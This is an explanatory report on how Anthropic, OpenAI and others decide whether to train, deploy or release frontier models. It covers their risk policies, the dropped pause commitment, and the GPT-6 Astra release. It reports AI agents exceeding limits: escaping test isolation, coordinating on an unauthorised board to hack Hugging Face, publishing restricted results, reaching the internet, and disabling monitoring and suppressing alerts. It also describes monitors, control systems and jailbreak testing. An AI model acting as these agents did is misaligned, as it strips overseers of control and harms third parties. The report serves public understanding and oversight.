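At Anthropic and OpenAI, top executives normally make the final decision about a model's risks. Specialists prepare the evidence, and board members oversee the result. The decision also depends heavily on the rule the executives apply, because the same model can be too dangerous under one rule and acceptable under another.

### From the assessment to the decision

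Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which covers every public model and the internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments.

The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and release. They then send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board.

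The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the case for going ahead. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role is major. Since the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, that officer may in practice decide whether the board and the Trust must approve the report.

Staff provide some check on the two executives, though an employee who disagrees with a decision can't stop a release. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and anyone on the staff can anonymously report a suspected violation, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

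Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so they don't line up with individual launches, which the Responsible Scaling Officer approves as they come. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it publishes a separate analysis. It has 30 days to do the same for an internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The next Risk Report must also review internal deployments that no report had covered and discuss whether the decisions to deploy still seem reasonable.

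A Risk Report can still influence later decisions, because Anthropic has to keep to the safeguards the report describes or record where it departed from them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 rewrite, says an earlier report on safeguards had this effect. When colleagues considered changing a filter or exempting a customer from it, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

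Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a standing committee called the Safety Advisory Group reads a Capabilities Report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. It then reads the Safeguards Report and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

If OpenAI's executives want to release a model against the advice of the company's internal advisory group, they have to overrule a formal recommendation. Anthropic's two approvers receive criticism, but no separate body recommends a decision to them. However, the members of OpenAI's group are company leaders too, and OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the public whether its leadership followed the group's advice.

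In November 2026, OpenAI described two safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. It wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions, so the group might not review all of them.

Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, plans for reducing severe risks went to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council. A model that had reached a critical level could be generally released only after a corporate governance body found the safety case adequate. Meta also decides for itself whether a High or Critical model meets its framework's conditions for release or further development.

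### What they can decide

The people making the decision can choose from a range of outcomes:

- Release the model to everyone with the existing safeguards.
- Add safeguards first and then release it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.
- Release it on narrower terms, for example only to vetted customers or without letting customers train it further.
- Ask for more evidence before deciding.
- Keep it for internal use.
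- Hold it back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.
- Stop developing it until adequate safeguards exist, as OpenAI's framework requires for a Critical model.

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group should recommend actions that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This favours extra safeguards and narrower releases over holding a model back. It makes sense if a narrower release would remove nearly all the danger, but it also means anyone who wants to hold a model back has to explain why nothing milder would work.

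### A limit on the risk

The simplest rule is to release a model only if its residual risk is below a set limit. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes a version of this rule, and the $160 million limit in the invented fraud example is another.

A fixed limit stays the same when a rival behaves badly, and if the company publishes it, outsiders can check decisions against it. But a fixed limit ignores the model's benefits. Suppose a model adds $170 million in fraud but also helps banks prevent $2 billion in fraud. A limit below $170 million would block the release, and the public would lose more than it would have with the model.

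A limit on the losses from each model also doesn't cap total losses. If ten companies each release a model that adds $104 million in separate frauds, the losses come to over $1 billion, even though every company stayed within its limit. Someone would have to set an overall limit and divide it among the companies, which no company can do alone.

### Weighing benefits against risks

A company can instead release a model if it expects the benefits to exceed the risks, a comparison Anthropic makes in its Risk Reports. This rule would allow the release of the model that helps the banks, and governments use a similar rule to approve medicines with serious side effects.

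Comparing expected deaths with expected lives saved works less well for rare catastrophes. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills ten million people, and its medical research is expected to save 12,000 lives a year. The expected deaths come to 10,000 a year, so the rule would allow its release. But the estimate of the disaster's likelihood could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which makes a margin of 2,000 lives meaningless. Many people would also refuse to risk ten million deaths for a gain of this size, even if the estimates were right.

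A company that releases a model gets the revenue while other people bear much of the risk, so it has a reason to overstate the benefits. Anthropic's policy makes this harder to avoid because, when the company relies on marginal risk, the benefits it discusses can include advancing the frontier of AI and being able to contribute to safety research. A company that believes it is more careful than its rivals could justify almost any release this way, since falling behind would always count as bad for safety.

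An AI company could borrow from the British nuclear rules by setting an upper limit on risk that no benefit can override, and weighing risks against benefits only below that limit. Arguments about benefits would then affect decisions only where a mistake would be survivable.

### How everyone can pass while the risk grows

The third rule lets a company release a model if it adds little to the risk that others already impose. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 10 in 10,000 without AI. Eight companies release models one after another, and each may raise the current chance by at most 5 in 10,000. Attackers use whichever model helps them most.

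| Company | Yearly chance of an attack after its release | Increase over the current chance | Increase over a world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 in 10,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 20 in 10,000 | 5 | 10 |
| Third | 25 in 10,000 | 5 | 15 |
| Eighth | 50 in 10,000 | 5 | 40 |

All eight companies follow the rule, and the chance of an attack ends up five times as high as it was without AI. The eighth model passes only because the seven before it had already raised that chance. If it had come first, it would have failed badly, because on its own it adds 40 in 10,000 to the chance of an attack.

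A single company also cannot undo the increase in risk. If the eighth company withdraws its model, attackers switch to the seventh's, and the chance falls only to 45 in 10,000. If all eight withdraw, it falls back to 10 in 10,000. Each company can therefore truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would achieve little, even though a joint withdrawal would remove most of the risk.

Measuring every model against a fixed baseline would prevent this, since only the first model would pass. But once a dangerous model is available to download, a company that withholds an equally capable one deprives its customers of the benefits and barely slows attackers. The marginal rule gives the right result in this case, so it is useful as an exception. A company that uses it should also publish the total risk, because readers can learn little from the added risk alone.

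In its policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it justifies going ahead on the grounds that it adds little risk while the industry's overall risk is high, it must describe what it knows about its competitors, how the comparison influenced its decision, and what it did to warn the public and press for regulation.

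### Anthropic gives up its commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy followed the first rule. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept risks below acceptable levels. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company would have to pause.

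A footnote to the commitment allowed an exception, and GovAI traces how it changed between versions. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The broader 2024 version said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did, Anthropic would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

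Version 3.0 removed the commitment on 24 February 2026, mainly because one company's restraint achieves little if the others carry on, as in the eight-company example. In its announcement, Anthropic also cited its ambiguous test results and a shift in US politics towards competitiveness and growth.

The safeguards for later levels also seemed too difficult for a single company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

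### What replaced it

Anthropic moved its strictest standards into recommendations for the whole industry and kept a smaller set of promises that it expects to meet whatever its rivals do. GovAI points out that Anthropic didn't weaken any protection already in place. The company did lower what it had promised for the future, including security against theft by states.

The replacements included Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress and can change the goals, though it says it will try not to weaken them just because it failed to meet them. By 2 April 2026, it had met two of the goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how keeping more or different data could improve its safeguards. These are useful first steps, but a company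 can meet goals like these without reducing its risk very much.

Anthropic also made three commitments that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a model past its threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
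| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first two commitments became relevant in November, when Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research. They leave a large gap, because a single careless competitor can release Anthropic from both promises to delay. Suppose Anthropic has two rivals with equally capable models, one careful and one reckless. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic has no lead, and the second doesn't apply because one rival is reckless.

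Poor information has the same effect. Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell whether a commitment applies. Under the old policy, it had to keep its strict safeguards unless it could point to a competitor without them. Under the new one, it can keep the weaker safeguards unless it has good evidence that it is clearly ahead or that its competitors are careful.

Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it clarified in version 3.1. In the current policy, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment requires it, but an outsider can't hold the company to a promise to consider something.

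### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many people had understood the old policy as a binding commitment. Some critics say that Anthropic employees described it to them that way, and that people chose where to work partly because of it. In their view, a company that can drop a commitment when it becomes inconvenient never made one. They accept that a policy can change as a company learns, but they expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards and keep its promise to stop if they weren't ready.

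Karnofsky accepts part of this criticism. He writes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, but points to the exception and to the company's right to revise the policy. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and says a voluntary pause was never one of the policies' main goals. He says they were meant to push companies to build safeguards sooner, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to create agreement about the risks. His 2024 Carnegie paper supports both readings, because it described commitments to delay development or deployment if needed but also suggested escape clauses in case other developers ignored them.

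Karnofsky's strongest argument is about honesty. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required security by then without pausing, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he felt enormous pressure to find that the models had not crossed one. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it.

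Anthropic's declaration in November that it had met the threshold for automated research gives this argument some support. The evidence was ambiguous enough that the company could have defended the opposite conclusion, and it might have found the declaration harder to make if it had required a pause. But the declaration stopped neither development nor releases, so it had less effect than it would have had under the old policy. The policy change made it easier for the company to admit a danger partly because doing so now has fewer consequences.

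Karnofsky also argues that a pause by one company wouldn't persuade others. He thinks the evidence will probably be too weak for a long time either to show that the risk is low or to convince the public that it is high. A company that paused during that period would seem to be raising a false alarm, and some rivals would treat its absence as an opportunity. GovAI is more hopeful. It thinks a pause could have encouraged action on the collective problem, and it expects much less reaction when a company reports that the risk is unacceptable but justifies going ahead.

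Karnofsky believes the old policy made Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse more robust than they would otherwise have been, because it made them a shared priority for the many departments that had to cooperate. He thinks the results for security were mixed. Staff disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by skilled insiders, and the focus on protecting model weights may have drawn effort away from more ordinary security work. He concludes that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and hopes the Roadmap will bring the same benefits without the threat of a pause.

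Karnofsky is less convincing when he predicts that no frontier company will slow down significantly because of such a policy. Six months later, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had first paused some work after assessing Astra's hacking abilities. InfoCom reports that OpenAI says this put it at a competitive disadvantage. A breach by one of its own models had also given OpenAI a reason to stop, and the pause was far shorter than the years Karnofsky had in mind. Still, it shows that a leading company will accept some delay without knowing whether its rivals will do the same.

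GovAI says Anthropic had three options: keep the commitment and pause, keep it but use the exception, or drop it openly. Using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. GovAI prefers dropping the commitment openly to making promises the company wouldn't keep, although its first reaction to the change was rather negative.

Karnofsky rejects the second course for a different reason. He expects that using the exception would have caused little public alarm and taught other companies that they could drop commitments that became inconvenient. But removing a commitment before it is tested may teach them much the same thing. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything like Risk Reports in return.

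GovAI also thinks Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on its rivals, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. Requiring board approval would take little effort and would close a gap in the current procedure, under which even a very capable model needs approval only if Anthropic's case for releasing it relies heavily on marginal risk.

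### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to lower its own requirements in an area where another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The company must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

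These conditions are stricter in some ways than Anthropic's current policy. The public would learn of the change, and OpenAI's safeguards would have to remain more protective than those of its least careful competitor, though they could be only slightly more protective. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards remove 63% of the added harm from its model and a rival's remove 5%. If OpenAI reduced its own to 10%, they would still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk could then rule out the change, and OpenAI might judge the increase in risk to be small because the rival's model was already available. The eight companies in the earlier example could each have made the same judgement.

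Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers their models whenever it judges safeguards. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to disclose that influence publicly, so a reader might not learn that a rival's release had made OpenAI's own release seem more acceptable.

Anthropic's policy requires the board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, while OpenAI's clause on rivals doesn't name anyone who must approve the change. It would be better to combine the two policies and require public notice, approval by people outside management, and a minimum level of protection that doesn't depend on what the worst competitor does.

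Both companies have since called for rules that would apply to all developers. According to InfoCom, OpenAI wants developers to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. For the first limit, the proof would focus on how well people can monitor the model. The proposal came hours after Amodei presented ideas for legislation on the pace of frontier development. GovAI had argued in response to the February change that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation, so Anthropic's call for rules is at least consistent with its reasoning.

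### Which versions are in force

OpenAI's rules on these decisions may soon change. In August the company announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, but the new version does not appear to have come out by early December. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it designated Astra as Critical before doing so.

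Anthropic has revised its policy four times since the February rewrite. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, appears to be the latest.

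## Decisions before release: training and internal use

Decisions about training and internal use need their own risk assessments because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development and that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

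### How an unreleased model can cause harm

Developers train and test frontier models by giving them tasks, tools and computers. If a model finds a way out of its test environment, it can act on other people's systems before anyone decides whether to release it.

Internal use gives a model much broader access. IT Home reports that OpenAI's employees can connect models to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. They also use AI agents on a scale that nobody could supervise by hand. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

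Anthropic's policy warns that a model an AI company relies on heavily could sabotage the training of its successors, or manipulate the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. The sabotage could corrupt a later model's assessment, and the harm might appear only after that model's release. Employees can also misuse internal tools, which may have fewer restrictions than public products. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls that even a company's chief executive can't easily get around.

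OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when a few employees used a model built to work alone for long periods. In one case, the model had instructions to share its results only inside the company, but it got around restrictions and published them. OpenAI's tests hadn't revealed this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

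OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do, so a company also needs to watch the model in limited use. This is a good reason to start with few users, but it makes internal use partly an experiment, whose risks the company needs to assess before starting. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it discovered a much more serious failure.

### The Hugging Face breach

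OpenAI had been testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment meant to isolate them, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that thousands of agents escaped and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board.

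According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents had by then been breaking into other systems unnoticed for two months. They had also gained access to some of OpenAI's own computers and exposed internal data to the public internet.

OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped during testing. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI therefore failed at risk assessment as well as security, because it had decided how closely to watch the tests before it knew how dangerous they were.

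OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a rule on safeguards during development, but that rule didn't apply to the tests because OpenAI hadn't yet found that any model had reached a Critical threshold.

After discovering the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restarted the work piece by piece under stricter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other tasks that needed more secure environments.

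OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems, so a single compromised component shouldn't be enough to let a model reach the internet. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model.

Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the models it covers, though the increase varies considerably between tasks. OpenAI also reported that the new security measures caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figures.

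A pause on one model doesn't necessarily slow a company's research as a whole. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models used about 85% of the freed computing power, so total use across the work that OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. Judging a pause therefore requires knowing what the company did with the freed computing power.

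### The September halt

On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access and sent queries to a public chatbot. Kahn points out that this was the first such escape OpenAI reported after announcing its August improvements, which were evidently not enough to prevent it. OpenAI said the incident exposed a gap in its network restrictions.

OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT Home. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company resumed training and internal use on 1 October, after barring internet access during frontier training.

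The company noticed this escape much faster than the one in July. Its monitoring system flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. The isolation had failed again, but this time the monitoring worked, though it might not every time. Later in October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

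### OpenAI's three stages

In November, OpenAI described how its protections change as a model moves from research to public use. The company relies less on isolation and more on alignment as the model gains access to more systems.

| Stage | What happens | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model in isolated environments, with no live internet access during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring |
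| Internal deployment | Employees use the model for practical work | Alignment, controls on the surrounding systems, and monitoring whenever the model uses tools |
| External deployment | Other people and organisations can use the model | Alignment and system controls, with monitoring in most settings |

A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage. The review covers the model and its safeguards, and the company must judge that the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it will have access to. The evidence includes tests of the model's alignment during research and of how easily a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes its plan to cheat in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that leaves the plan out. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out of the research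 environment, to check that the isolation still holds as models improve.

OpenAI requires an approved safety justification for any research task in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system through which staff can stop a task. If that system fails, it blocks the models' output until it is working again, so a failure should interrupt research rather than leave models running unsupervised.

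The move to internal deployment is the hardest to judge because the model gains access to valuable systems and the company can no longer rely mainly on isolation. Monitoring is also less dependable if the model can interfere with it. OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

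### What the rules require for internal use

Anthropic, California and the EU all have rules that cover unreleased models, but the rules differ in what a company must do and who finds out.

| Rule | What the company must do | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Publish an analysis within 30 days for an internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | The public, with redactions |
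| California's SB 53 | Send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| The EU's Code of Practice | Assess risks during development, and continue developing or using a model only if they are acceptable | The AI Office, mainly through the safety framework and the Model Report |

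Anthropic's rule gives the public the most information, but it only sets a deadline for explaining a decision and doesn't require outside approval beforehand. Employees could already be using the model when Anthropic publishes its analysis.

California's summaries are confidential because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. They are also too infrequent to warn of a fast-moving problem. OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for two months, which could fall entirely between two summaries, and the company couldn't have reported what it didn't know about. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says that under the law, the state trusts companies to design their own practices while government bodies check their claims. It adds that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI. Without that ability, officials reading a summary would largely have to trust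 the company's account.

The Code comes closest to setting a real condition on internal use, though the company still sets its own limits. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to meet the Code, risk assessment "may" take place during development, which is only a loose commitment on timing. The Model Report is due around the time of release, so a company that never releases a model may never have to submit one for it. The Commission has also given conflicting accounts of when the Act itself applies, so it is unclear what the Commission could enforce.

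Amodei wants a law that would require companies to assess safety, alignment and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. The law would let authorities block internal use as well as releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

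Anthropic has also postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic wants to improve its security and the model's alignment first, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Delaying at this stage means the company won't have to guard a dangerous model while the protections are unfinished.

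### Whether to keep the strongest models internal

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. They worried most that reinforcement learning can teach models to game their rewards and bypass safeguards, and that advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning.

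Keeping a model internal prevents the public from misusing it and makes it easier to shut down. A company could instead offer limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications, as Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes.

Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. The escapes in July and September support Anthropic's point, since both happened during training or testing. A company that withholds a model can also keep using it to build a stronger one, while outside researchers have less chance to find the withheld model's faults.

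The safety a company gains by keeping a model internal depends on why the model is dangerous. If the model follows instructions reliably but could help a novice make a weapon, keeping it from the public removes most of the risk, provided the company can prevent theft of the model and misuse by staff. If the model deceives the people overseeing it, much of the danger remains inside the company, which would then need to restrict internal use as well or stop training.

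### What outsiders can see

Outsiders have learned most about these decisions after something went wrong, and often on the company's terms. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate the July breach, but they could examine only the week of the attack on Hugging Face and spend only a few days in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI's report covered the full two months in less depth. METR also used AI models to analyse the agents' records, and its chief scientist said the agents' reasoning often swayed those models.

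California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had misled the public about its safety and that its testing was a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

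ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, study its unreleased models and internal systems. Apollo will publish two reports, including one on internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

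Critics consider this access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI says the organisations can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Until then, the organisations may judge whether a model is safe enough for internal use without seeing the discussions that led the company to allow it.

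## A worked case: the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, the company had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as Critical, the top level of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published its findings in stages, so outsiders can compare the evidence the company had and the actions it took at each date with what the framework required.

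### 7 August: OpenAI cannot rule out Critical

On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, meaning it could attack well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's announcement the next day, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), cites internal tests and expert assessments but gives no scores. Help Net Security noted that the finding was preliminary.

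On a strict reading, the framework's halt on developing Critical models didn't yet apply, because OpenAI had only failed to rule out that Astra was at that level. The company still paused internal work on Astra, except for work that met new, stricter security rules requiring measures such as isolated test environments, limited network access and encrypted weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

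Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading company slowing development of a model because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic had earlier limited Mythos to approved organisations, but that restricted the model's use, not its development.

On 10 August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its existing GPT-5.6 Sol model that refused fewer security requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, two levels of access for approved defenders. Both levels later became part of the plan for releasing Astra-class models.

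### The pauses, and the restart on 28 August

The two-week training pause after the Hugging Face breach covered some of Astra's training, although Astra was not involved in the breach. OpenAI held back larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough for it to continue.

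On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run it had paused, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. According to OpenAI, the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra. The restart therefore mattered more for those versions than for the model OpenAI launched six days later.

OpenAI restarted the run four days before it formally rated Astra Critical. In August, it had to work out what safeguards a Critical model needs during development, and then decide whether it had met its own standard. Its new rules required a model to pass alignment tests before internal use, and then go through a period of restricted use before more employees could run it as a coding agent. These requirements are substantial, but OpenAI didn't publish the passing scores for the tests.

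### 1 September: the Critical designation

By September, OpenAI had results from automated tests, from its own experts and from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these among others:

| Test | Task | Astra | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 published flaws in a browser component | 100% | GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later: 81.7% |
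| OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench | Exploit 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff | 31.5% | GPT-6 Sol: 5.5% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break through software similar to what OpenAI uses internally | 10 of 22 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 22 |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 34 of 226 |

OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated the perfect score, so it built the newer test. In one task, the model had failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. Contamination may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 31.5%. ExploitBench scores are based on a model's best results from five attempts, while the newer figure appears to be a plain success rate, and the newer flaws may be harder. The published results also show what Astra can do with Daybreak Blue access,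 not with the safeguards that ordinary users get.

OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a goal and standard research tools, and supervised it for safety without offering ideas. It found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. The browser attack took 29 hours, plus another 12 after the experts noticed that the first browser version lacked some of the protections in the official release. The operating system attack took less than 12 hours.

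Irregular's results were less clear. Its testers saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, or novel attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI's experts described success against two. OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short of Critical, but it chose the stricter rating.

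A later test supports that choice. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that Astra had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) notes as caveats that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

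Astra rated High for biology and chemistry and below High for automated AI research, so only the cyber rating raised the requirements.

### 3 September: release with restrictions

Before release, the framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On 1 September, OpenAI announced both that it had rated Astra Critical and that the model met this standard. The halt for Critical models never began as a separate step, because OpenAI had already decided that the safeguards were good enough when it acknowledged that Astra had crossed the threshold.

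OpenAI released Astra to the public with its strongest cyber functions restricted. A small group of testers got access for advanced security work first, and Daybreak Blue users were to follow. To measure how much the restrictions limit security work, OpenAI asked Astra to prove that software flaws were exploitable. It completed 2.4% of these tasks with the default safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

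OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often, applied stricter refusals to accounts it considered risky, and monitored the model's actions for signs that it was exceeding its instructions. The monitor runs alongside the model and doesn't approve each action first, so harm can happen before it intervenes.

OpenAI tested Astra's refusal training with a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company tested both models without the filters that protect the public version, so attackers should find it harder to get help from the full system.

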